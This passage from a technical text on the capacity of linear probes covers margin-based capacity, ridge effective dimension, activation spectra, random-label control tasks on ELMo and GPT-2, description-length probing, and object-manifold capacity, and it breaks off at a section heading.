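where x_i is the activation vector, y_i its label, b the bias and ‖w‖ the length of the weight vector. The left-hand side is the distance of the point from the boundary, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side, and κ is the required *margin*.

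The activations are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the distances of the inputs from a typical plane through the origin have a standard deviation of 1. A margin of κ = 1 therefore requires every input to be at least one standard deviation from the separating plane. This distance is small compared with the length of a typical vector, which is 64 in 4,096 dimensions, so a rotation of less than one degree could move the vector through the margin.

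For random labels, the capacity per dimension is

$$\alpha(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}(t+\kappa)^2\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt\right]^{-1}.$$

The integral is the average squared amount by which inputs fall short of the margin κ when the plane is chosen without looking at the labels. An input's signed distance from that plane, positive on the correct side, is −t and follows a normal distribution. The input falls short by t + κ whenever t is greater than −κ. At capacity, the squared shortfalls of all N inputs add up to d. With no margin, half the inputs are on the wrong side and their average squared distance is 1, so the integral is ½ and the capacity is two labels per dimension.

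| Margin κ | Capacity per dimension | Capacity with 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | about 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | about 3,940 |
| 1 | 0.52 | about 2,130 |
| 2 | 0.20 | about 820 |

With a margin of half a standard deviation, the capacity is below one label per dimension. At that margin, some labellings of d inputs in general position have no solution, although Cover's theorem guarantees that all of them are separable when no margin is required.

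Gardner derived the formula by calculating the volume of weight vectors that satisfy all the conditions, using the replica method from the physics of disordered magnets. This volume is exponentially large in d below capacity and vanishes at capacity. Chung notes that Gardner's result, unlike Cover's count, depends on the statistics of the inputs, although the exact shape of each activation's distribution matters little.

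This dependence makes the geometry of a real layer important. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 100 strong directions with variance 1 and 3,996 weak ones with variance 0.001. With no margin, the weak directions count as much as the strong ones, so the capacity is 8,192 labels. With a required margin of 0.5, a head that reads only the strong directions can fit about 96 random labels, by Gardner's formula with d = 100.

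The weak directions cannot add much. If every input clears the margin, then the average distance on the correct side is at least 0.5 as well. That average cannot exceed the length of the vector

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

With coin-flip labels, the expected squared length of this vector is the total variance divided by N, or 104/N. This falls below 0.5² once N exceeds 416, so the capacity with this margin is between about 96 and 416. If all 4,096 directions had variance 1, the capacity would be about 3,940.

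The noise in the activations determines whether the lower number applies. An experimenter who stores the vectors exactly and never changes the inputs can use the weak directions freely. But running the model on slightly different hardware or rewording the prompt may change the activations by more than the signal in the weak directions, which would flip the labels that rely on them.

### Penalised probes and effective dimension

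Most training recipes for probes include a penalty on large weights, which is a form of *regularisation*. *Ridge regression* minimises the average squared loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To produce scores of a given size from a direction with variance s, the head needs a weight proportional to 1/√s, so the penalty is proportional to 1/s. In the layer above, the penalty for using a weak direction is 1,000 times as large as for a strong one.

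Ridge regression shrinks the fit along each direction by the factor s/(s+λ). The sum of these factors is the *effective dimension*:

$$d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda},$$

where the s_i are the variances of the training activations along their principal directions, with the mean at zero. A direction with variance far above λ counts as almost 1, one with variance λ counts as ½, and one far below λ counts as almost 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the quantity as a soft count of the directions above the scale that λ sets.

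For the layer with 100 strong and 3,996 weak directions:

| Penalty λ | From strong directions | From weak directions | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3,996 | 4,096 |
| 0.0001 | 100.0 | 3,633 | 3,733 |
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 1,998 | 2,098 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 363 | 462 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 40 | 130 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 4 | 54 |

The effective dimension divided by N is the average leverage of a ridge probe, so it shows how strongly the probe can bend towards each label. It does not simply replace d in the accuracy formula. The penalty shrinks the scores, while accuracy depends only on their signs. In a ridge fit with equal leverages, the noise variance in the earlier derivation becomes

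$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2-\left(\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{N}\right)^2 .$$

With λ = 0.01 and 8,192 random labels, this gives a training accuracy of about 69%. Without a penalty, the probe would reach 84%. Putting 462 dimensions into the unpenalised formula would give about 60%, which is too low.

The effect of a penalty λ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the variances by 100, so the same λ then has the effect that λ/100 had before. Two labs that use the same λ on different layers may therefore be training probes with very different effective dimensions.

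A control task with random labels should therefore use the same penalty and activation scale as the real task. Otherwise, the two scores reflect different effective dimensions.

### Spectra of language-model activations

In language models, the variances usually fall off gradually, not in one sharp step as in the example. The list of variances from largest to smallest is the *spectrum* of the activations. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the spectrum inside feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as a power law in which the k-th largest variance is proportional to k^−a. When a is greater than 2, most of the variance lies in the first few directions, and widening the layer hardly changes that. With a equal to 2 and 4,096 dimensions, the first ten directions hold about 94% of the variance.

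Word frequencies may be one source of such spectra. A few tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) make up much of any text, while most are rare. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under its assumptions about the embeddings, that the covariance of the vectors a model first assigns to tokens inherits the power-law decay of the token frequencies. This result does not by itself determine the spectrum in later layers.

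When the feature variances follow a power law, the effective dimension has no single natural value, because it keeps growing as the penalty λ shrinks. If the variances are exactly 1/k² in 4,096 dimensions, the effective dimension is about 15 at λ = 0.01 and about 154 at λ = 0.0001. The rank, and therefore the d in Cover's count, remains 4,096 as long as no variance is zero.

Researchers who measure the dimensionality of activations often report a different number, the *effective rank*. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines it through the singular values σ_k of the table of activations. When the activations have mean zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The effective rank is

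$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly m. If the kth variance is 1/k² in 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 430, but a head with weights of any size could still separate a typical random labelling of 8,000 such points in general position. Effective rank describes how evenly the activations spread across directions, so doubling it does not give the head's capacity.

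The effective rank measured for a model can also depend on how the results are averaged. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity* computes the effective rank for each batch of tokens and averages the results, so no value can exceed the number of tokens in a batch. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which studies models with 0.6 billion weights on examples of 32,000 tokens, first averages the spectra over examples and training runs, then computes one effective rank from the average.

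Both measurements describe tables of tokens from a batch or a single long example. A typical probe instead trains on one vector from each of many texts, so neither number directly describes its training set. Different texts can use different directions, so a pooled table may have a higher rank than any of its parts. A head's capacity depends on the table it trains on.

### Inputs in several low-dimensional pieces

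Even the rank of the right table can be misleading if some inputs are concentrated in a small part of the space. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei study data made up of several pieces, each of which may span fewer dimensions than the whole. They define capacity as the largest N for which at least half of all dichotomies are separable for almost every sample of N inputs. They prove that this capacity equals twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans.

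For example, suppose that greetings span 50 dimensions of a layer and all other prompts span a separate 2,000. The whole set has rank 2,050, which suggests a capacity of 4,100, but the theorem gives 100. A guarantee for almost every sample must include samples that consist entirely of greetings, because their probability is not zero. If greetings make up 5% of the prompts, the chance that 101 random prompts are all greetings is less than one in 10^131.

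In an ordinary random sample, the typical capacity lies between these figures, at about 2,000 prompts. The two groups span separate dimensions, so the head can choose its weights for each group independently, and a labelling is separable if it is separable within each group. A sample of about 2,000 prompts contains about 100 greetings, which is the capacity for that group. The other 1,900 prompts span 1,900 dimensions, so the head can still fit any labelling of them. Making greetings more common would lower the typical capacity.

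The same paper reconciles this with the rule that the rank replaces d by using a second quantity, the *Kruskal rank*, which is the largest number s such that every group of s activation vectors is linearly independent. If s is at least 1, the number of separable dichotomies lies between C(N,s) and C(N,r), where r is the ordinary rank and C is Cover's count. When the points are in general position within the space they span, s equals r, so the number is exactly C(N,r).

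When s is smaller than r, the count lies strictly between the bounds. In the earlier example of a head with a bias and four points in a plane, exactly three of them on a line, the rank r is 3 and the Kruskal rank s is 2. The bounds are 8 and 14, and the count is 12. In the greetings example, a sample with more than 50 greetings has a Kruskal rank of at most 50, however many dimensions the other prompts add.

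A piece can be curved. A circle around the origin is a one-dimensional curve, but it spans a plane, so its capacity is four points. A curve that keeps bending in new directions can span 100 dimensions and have a capacity of 200 points. The number of ways the inputs can vary is therefore only a lower limit on the dimension that determines capacity. If a network maps a non-negligible share of inputs to the zero vector, the capacity under this definition is zero, because a head without a bias cannot give those inputs either label.

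The definition is especially pessimistic for sparse data. If every activation vector is a combination of 50 out of 4,096 basic directions, the capacity is only 100, regardless of the total number of directions. This limit comes from samples in which all inputs happen to use the same 50 directions. When inputs use varied combinations, a random sample spans far more dimensions, so a head can fit many more labels.

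The rank of a table of activations is easy to compute, but its Kruskal rank is computationally hard to find in general, because doing so involves checking groups of vectors for linear dependence. Experimenters can instead compute the rank separately for groups of examples that seem likely to span few dimensions, such as prompts built from one template. If a template's 500 examples span only 30 dimensions, a head can fit random labels on about 60 of those examples, even if the full training set has rank 4,096.

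## Random labels for word types in ELMo

A probe that recognises a word can memorise a label for it and apply that label wherever the word recurs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this kind of memorisation, and most random-label checks on language-model probes are based on it. The paper studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the surrounding words.

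Probes on ELMo identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, about 97% of the time. The vectors may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have memorized a tag for each word, such as verb for "walk" and noun for "table". Memorized tags would be right for most words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a small network on ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, and it got 93.7% of the tags right.

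### One random tag per word

Linguists call a distinct word a *type* and each of its occurrences a *token*. Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each type one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gives all tokens of that type the same tag. If "walk" is assigned "preposition", it is labeled a preposition in every sentence of both the training and test text. The random assignment follows the frequencies of the real tags, so guessing a common tag is right about as often as it would be with the real ones.

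The random tag is unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify the word and have memorised its tag. The probe's best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles with hand-made grammatical annotation. Its training part has 39,832 sentences and 950,028 tokens. A linear probe for 45 tags has 45 weight vectors and predicts the tag with the highest score. Hewitt and Liang compared it with networks that have one or two hidden layers, by default with 1,000 units each. All the probes read ELMo's first context-dependent layer, and the scores are accuracies on held-out sentences:

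| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | Fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

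With default settings, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. The larger probe's 97.3% on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, because the larger probe could have achieved much of that accuracy by memorising each word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to limit the probes. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did not reliably make the networks more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well. The caption of the results table gives 10 hidden units for the tuned network, while one sentence in the text gives 45. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also worked at the right strength, but this was hard to find.

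Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also made the tag probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that real tags need fewer examples than random ones. But part of the effect must arise because a smaller training text contains fewer of the test words, which lowers the best possible score on the control task for every probe.

They also ran a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe is bilinear: it rates a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. It scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which its table lists for the version with dropout.) The network with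 one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

### Counting words and weights

ELMo's first layer gives each token 1,024 activations, so a linear probe for 45 labels has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights, not counting biases. A million words of newspaper text contain tens of thousands of word types. If there are 40,000, the linear probe has about one weight per type. The default network with one hidden layer has 1,069,000 weights, about 27 per type and more than one per training token. With this many weights, it unsurprisingly memorises most of the random labels.

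The linear probe's 71.2% needs more explanation. Suppose each type had a single vector and any 1,024 of these vectors were linearly independent. Each of the 45 weight vectors could then produce any scores on 1,024 types, so the probe could give those types any tags.

That is only one type in 40, but some types are far more frequent than others. Under Zipf's law, which natural text roughly follows, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. With 40,000 types, the ten most common would make up about 26% of all tokens, the top 100 about 46%, and the top 1,024 about 67%. These words also count more in training, because the loss is summed over tokens, so a word that occurs 10,000 times has 10,000 times the weight of a word that occurs once. A probe that fits the labels of a thousand common words and guesses the rest would thus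 score close to what Hewitt and Liang measured.

The close match is partly luck, because the simplified count has two errors that push in opposite directions. It is too low because it includes only the types that the probe is certain to fit, and a probe can usually fit more, just as a two-class head can usually fit nearly 2d random labels. It is too high because it ignores context, which spreads the tokens of a word over a cloud of points in ELMo's first layer, and a cloud is harder to label correctly than a single point. Voita and Titov's results show the effect of this spread, as their network with two hidden layers got 96.3% of random tags right on the input layer, 91.9% on the first context-dependent layer and 89.4% on the second.

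The same count explains why limiting the rank of the linear probe has so little effect. A probe of rank 10 computes all 45 scores from 10 weighted sums of the activations. This cuts the number of weights from 46,080 to 10,690 but lowers accuracy on random tags only from 71.2% to 64.0%.

Two weighted sums are enough to fit any assignment of 45 tags to 1,024 linearly independent vectors. The tags can be placed at evenly spaced points around a circle, and because the vectors are independent, the two sums can be chosen to send each word to its tag's point. If a tag's score measures how far the word lies in that tag's direction, the correct tag always has the highest score, but only by about 1% over its neighbours, which are 8 degrees away. A low-rank probe can therefore fit as many types as a full-rank probe in principle, but with much smaller margins.

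Word identity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe scores 97.2% on real tags in ELMo's first context-dependent layer and 96.6% in the second, but it also scores higher on random tags in the first layer, at 71.2% compared with about 65%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may yield higher accuracy on real tags only because the probe can identify words more easily there, not because the layer represents parts of speech better.

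### Labels shuffled example by example

Many recent papers use a simpler check that gives every example its own random label. The result means something different, because a probe can't learn any of the test labels from the training set.

If each test label is drawn independently of everything else, no probe's expected accuracy on the test set can exceed the share of the most common label. With three equally common labels, expected accuracy is one third whether the probe has ten weights or ten billion, so only training accuracy can be used to measure how many labels a probe can fit.

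In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents found by a search. They trained linear classifiers on single layers to predict whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. Accuracy on 1,435 test examples ranged from 69% to 91% across 16 models. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy averaged 33.2% over 13 of the models, and each model's average was between 32.6% and 34.1%.

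The appendix does not state which examples the shuffled runs were scored on, but they must have been held out. A typical layer has a few thousand activations, and a linear classifier with that many inputs would get far more than a third of the shuffled labels right on the roughly 5,000 examples it was trained on.

Huq and colleagues conclude that the accuracy depends on meaningful labels "rather than the classifier simply separating arbitrary classes". The first claim follows, but the second doesn't, because a classifier that could fit every possible labelling of the training examples would also score 33% on the test set with shuffled labels. Their evidence against memorisation is the high held-out accuracy with real labels, which the shuffled run neither strengthens nor weakens.

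*Cosine Misleads* (2026) makes the same inference in a study of models that answer questions about images. It assigns each benchmark question a random answer from A to D and attributes any accuracy above chance to the capacity of the probe. It scored the real labels by five-fold cross-validation, testing each question with a probe that did not train on it. If it scored the random labels the same way, the expected accuracy of any probe would be 25%, and "selectivity" would just be accuracy minus chance.

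Shuffling still gives the correct baseline when some labels are more common than others, and it can expose a flawed procedure. For example, if researchers try every layer and report the best test score, even shuffled labels will tend to score above chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its shuffled control only as a check on the association between labels and representations. It limits capacity separately, by using random weighted sums to compress each activation vector to 64 numbers. By Cover's count, a two-class head on 64 numbers has a capacity of 128 random labels.

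### The length of a description

Voita and Titov proposed replacing accuracy with *description length*, a measure that takes memorising into account. They use the same setup MacKay used to explain capacity, with a sender and a receiver. The sender transmits a probe along with any corrections the receiver needs to recover every label exactly, and the description length is the total number of bits sent. A probe that has memorised a long list takes more bits to send than one that has found a simple rule.

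Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways. In the *variational code*, the sender specifies each weight only as precisely as necessary:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_w(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here α is a distribution of weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, measured by how far β departs from α. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the probe. A label that the probe predicts with probability ½ takes one bit, and a label that it predicts with near certainty takes almost none.

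The *online code* transmits the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. The sender first transmits 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on these labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until the receiver has all the labels. A probe that learns well from few examples gives a short code.

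For the part-of-speech task, Voita and Titov used the network with two hidden layers. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| Input | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| First | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| First | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| Second | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| Second | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

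Encoding the 950,028 training tags without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. A probe on the first context-dependent layer reduces this about 60-fold for real tags and 11-fold for random ones. The probe's accuracy on the two sets of tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode.

On the input layer, accuracy is higher for random tags than for real ones, presumably because a word such as "walk" always has the same random tag, while its correct tag depends on context. The real tags still have a shorter description length, but the random tags take only about 1.6 times as many bits, not the "at least twice" that Voita and Titov state for all layers. They repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe settings. The random task had higher accuracy in eight of them, but it never had the shorter description length.

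The codes for the random labels are about as long as a list giving each word type's label. Specifying one of 45 tags takes at most 5.5 bits, so a list for 40,000 types would take at most 220,000 bits. The code for the input layer is not much longer, at 267,000 bits. The code grows in later layers because the probe must also learn to recognise each word in varying contexts.

The variational method also removes hidden units that add more to the description length than they save, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand. On ELMo's first context-dependent layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

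A description length measures how strongly the activations are related to one particular set of labels, not how many arbitrary labels a probe could fit. It is only an upper limit, since a different kind of probe or a better training procedure might find a shorter code.

### Does a good probe have to be simple?

Hewitt and Liang designed their control so that only the probe itself could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenge this assumption. If random tags tested only the probe, then accuracy on them should not depend much on the network underneath. They tried the control on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with its weights reset to random values:

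| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Prompting, the paper's own method, has no separate probe. It trains a series of artificial input vectors that precede the sentence and steer the model to produce the tag itself. Its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags, is under 20 points, the lowest of the three methods. Yet it barely learns anything on the reset network, which suggests that its accuracy comes from what GPT-2 has learned. The trained model evidently makes words easy to identify, which helps prompting fit the random tags and so lowers its selectivity.

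Training for only one pass through the data may partly explain the size of the drop. Hewitt and Liang saw the opposite effect, as their linear probe did slightly better on random tags with an untrained network than with ELMo's first layer. But their untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, whereas resetting GPT-2 removed its trained word vectors too.

Both results show that control accuracy depends on the probe and the representation together. Hewitt and Liang partly anticipated this, since they used the same dependence to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity, which subtracts control accuracy from task accuracy, therefore cannot separate what the representation encodes from what the probe has learned. Control accuracy is still suitable for measuring how many labels a head can fit on given activations, because that capacity also depends on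 both the head and the activations.

Tiago Pimentel and co-authors raised a more basic objection in 2020, arguing that researchers should always use the best probe they can find. In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's summary, the best probe reveals the most linguistic information in the representation. By an inequality that Voita and Titov use, the number of bits a probe saves when encoding the labels cannot, on average, exceed the information that the activations carry about them. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on that information, and a deliberately weakened probe gives a looser one.

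The argument holds if the question is whether the information is present at all, but the answer to that question is nearly always yes. As Hewitt and Liang point out, if a representation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. By that standard, no layer could do better than the original sentence. Researchers who limit their probes want to know how easily the information can be extracted, and someone who plans to use a linear reward head needs to know how much a linear readout can extract.

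Even after tuning, the networks in Hewitt and Liang's dependency task reached up to 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe, so a bilinear probe may miss some of the syntactic information in ELMo. But flexible probes can also introduce errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the network often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the annotators and usually the linear probe labelled it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network found separate signs of a plural and of a name and combined them itself.

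### Which examples should share a label

A control task can measure memorisation on held-out data only if some unit appears in both the training and test sets and always has the same label. For part-of-speech tagging, that unit is the word. Aduah and Meyer (2025) reused this design for six languages in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* and found positive selectivity in every layer for all of them except Igbo. They could not apply it to news topic classification, because whole articles don't recur, and could not easily extend it to names that span several words. For those tasks, they compared trained models with untrained ones.

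*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to probes that predict a number, such as the logarithm of a word's frequency. Its training and test sets share word types, so the control probe can score well by memorising their labels. If the test set had contained only new words, every control probe would have scored at chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects control tasks for its probes, which count the characters in a word, on the grounds that a probe can't work out the count from the word's identity alone.

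A control can also show that the scoring is too lenient. *Steerable but Not Decodable* scores probes on their top ten guesses. On a task with about eight possible colours, the probe for one version of Meta's Llama language model scored 82% on real labels and 88% on control labels. The control matched or beat the real task in all six models, so the paper did not count any of these probes as a success.

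Other designs preserve a pattern that a probe could exploit and randomise everything else. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing quantity as they read a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence the whole series of labels from another, so a label still depends on its position but no longer on the sequence the network is reading. The control probes matched the accuracy of guessing from position alone, about 50% for odd or even, while the real probes scored almost 100%. Because each sequence gets an unrelated series, this control tests whether a probe relies on position and cannot measure capacity.

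Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use one control of each kind. They study models that write out their reasoning before answering, and insert the activation vector from each reasoning token into a second run in which the model must answer immediately. A vector counts as "recovering" if that answer is correct, and a linear probe is trained to predict which vectors are recovering. Vectors from earlier tokens recover the answer more often than those from later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting a token's position.

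In the first control, every position in the text gets one random label, which all vectors at that position share. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. The second keeps the real labels but shuffles them among vectors at the same position, so that only the success rate of each position remains. The scores below are averages over 25 tasks and give the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance:

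| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The reasoning is at most 400 tokens long, so the first control has at most 400 random labels per task. Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions. If all vectors at a position were identical, and those for different positions were linearly independent, the probe could fit every label. It scores only 0.615, so its score is limited by how clearly the vectors encode position, not by the number of weights. The second control shows that position is a poor predictor of the real labels. The real probes beat this second control on every task in both models. On a set of questions about causes, though, Qwen's probe scores only 0.524, slightly below the first control.

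## Random labels for whole categories of inputs

Most behaviours apply to a whole category of inputs, such as all photographs of dogs or all paraphrases of one request, and a head must give every member the same label. Each coin flip then decides the label of a category, as it decided the tag of a word type in ELMo. The relevant capacity is the number of categories a head can label arbitrarily while getting every member right.

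The activation vectors of a category form a cloud of points, which neuroscientists call an *object manifold*. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rates a representation by the largest number of clouds that a plane can very probably separate when each cloud gets a random label. Dividing that number by the number of dimensions, d, gives the *manifold capacity* α.

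### From a single point to a scatter of points

Manifold capacity cannot exceed two categories per dimension. A weight vector that labels P whole categories correctly also correctly labels any P points chosen one from each category. By Cover's count, once P reaches 2d, such points can be labelled correctly for at most half of the possible labellings. The capacity equals two when every category is a single point.

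At the other extreme, the members of a category have nothing in common. Suppose P categories each have M points, all drawn independently from one distribution symmetric about the origin. Changing a point's label has the same effect on separability as reflecting the point through the origin, and reflection leaves the distribution unchanged. Every labelling of the MP points is therefore equally likely to be separable, including those that give all members of a category the same label. By Cover's formula, a labelling has a one-half chance of being separable when MP = 2d, so the capacity is α = 2/M.

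A head with 4,096 weights can label about 82 unstructured categories of 100 members each, or 8,192 categories that are single points. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives limits of 2/M and 2 structured categories per weight, where M is the number of members in each category. The lower limit has exceptions, even when categories have only two members.

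### Counting groups of points

Rotondo and colleagues extend Cover's count to groups of k points that must share a label. All points have the same length, and every group has the same angles between its points. They average the count over random positions and orientations of the groups.

For pairs separated by an angle θ, let Ψ be the share of planes through the origin that leave both points on the same side. This share is 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians. Let C(P,d) now be the average number of separable labellings of P pairs. To add a pair, start with one of its points. Cover's argument gives C(P,d) + C(P,d−1) labellings. Some of these, C(P,d−1) + C(P,d−2) of them, are possible with a plane that passes through the second point, which can therefore take whichever label it needs. Of the rest, a share Ψ happens to give both points the same label. Adding these up gives

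$$C(P+1,d)=\Psi\,C(P,d)+C(P,d-1)+(1-\Psi)\,C(P,d-2).$$

For single points, each new random label had the same effect as a coin flip that removes one dimension if it lands heads. A new pair removes no dimension with probability Ψ/2, one with probability ½ and two with probability (1−Ψ)/2. The average is 3/2 − Ψ, so

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{3/2-\Psi}=\frac{2}{1+2\theta/\pi}.$$

| Angle between the two points | Capacity per dimension | Pairs with 4,096 weights |
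|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 8,192 |
| 60° | 1.2 | about 4,920 |
| 90° | 1 | 4,096 |
| 120° | 0.86 | about 3,510 |
| Nearly 180° | 0.67 | about 2,730 |

Two random points are almost at right angles in a high-dimensional space, which gives the expected capacity of 2/M = 1. Pairs at wider angles have a lower capacity, so a category whose members point away from each other is harder to label than one whose members are random.

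For groups of k points, the formula is

$$\alpha=\left(k-\tfrac12-\sum_{l=2}^{k}\psi_l\right)^{-1},$$

where ψ_l is the probability that a random plane leaves the l-th point on the same side as the previous l−1, given that those are all on one side. If the points coincide, every ψ_l is 1 and the capacity is 2. If they are all at right angles, every ψ_l is ½ and the capacity is 2/k.

If every request has ten paraphrases, each at 60° to the others, then ψ_l = l/(l+1) and the capacity is about 0.5 requests per dimension. A head with 4,096 weights could then fit random labels to about 2,000 requests, or 20,000 sentences. If all the sentences were at right angles, it could fit only 819 requests.

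Simulations by Rotondo and colleagues closely matched the theory for pairs and triples, but the general formula is an approximation. For three points spread evenly around the origin, it gives 0.46, while the theory of flat two-dimensional categories gives 0.40.

### Clouds shaped like balls

Some categories have no natural number of members, such as all possible photographs of a dog. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, model each category as a solid ball that occupies D of the d dimensions. Its radius R is measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and its centre and axes point in random directions. Extending Gardner's replica calculation to these balls gives, for a margin of zero,

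$$\frac1\alpha=\int_0^\infty\! dt\,\chi_D(t)\left[\int_{-t/R}^{Rt}\! Dt_0\,\frac{(Rt-t_0)^2}{1+R^2}+\int_{-\infty}^{-t/R}\! Dt_0\,\big(t_0^2+t^2\big)\right].$$

Here Dt₀ stands for an average over a standard normal variable t₀, and χ_D is the probability density of the length of a vector with D standard normal coordinates.

As in Gardner's formula, the right-hand side is the average squared correction per category to a plane that ignores the labels. The centre of a ball lies at a signed distance t₀ from that plane, positive on the correct side, and the ball extends a distance Rt towards the plane. There are three cases:

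- If t₀ is greater than Rt, the whole ball is already on the correct side and no correction is necessary.
- If t₀ is between −t/R and Rt, the cheapest correction shifts the plane until it just touches the ball. The inner integral on the left adds up these costs.
- If t₀ is below −t/R, the cheapest correction makes the plane contain the entire ball, at a cost of t₀² + t².

The formula gives a capacity of 2 at R = 0 and 2/(D+1) at R = 1. When R is very large, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all D axes of every ball. This uses up PD dimensions and leaves d − PD for labelling the P centres, so P = 2(d − PD) and the capacity is 2/(2D+1).

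A ball with D = 1 is a line segment, and a segment lies on one side of a plane exactly when both its ends do. The formula for segments, 1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R, comes from statistical physics and is identical to the result for pairs, which comes from counting.

For a head with 4,096 weights and categories that each vary in 20 dimensions, the integral gives:

| Radius R | Capacity per dimension | Categories with 4,096 weights |
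|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | about 4,290 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | about 1,990 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | about 850 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | about 490 |
| 1 | 0.095 | about 390 |
| Very large | 0.049 | about 200 |

A radius of only a tenth of the distance to the centre nearly halves the capacity, because a ball with many dimensions almost always has some point that lies far towards the plane. Chung and colleagues show that small balls in many dimensions have about the same capacity as single points with a margin of R√D. For R = 0.1 and D = 20, that margin is 0.45, and Gardner's formula gives about 4,230 categories. For larger balls, Chung and colleagues approximate the capacity by (1 + 1/R²)/D, so halving the number of dimensions in which a category varies roughly doubles the number of categories that a head can label.

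### Categories that resemble one another

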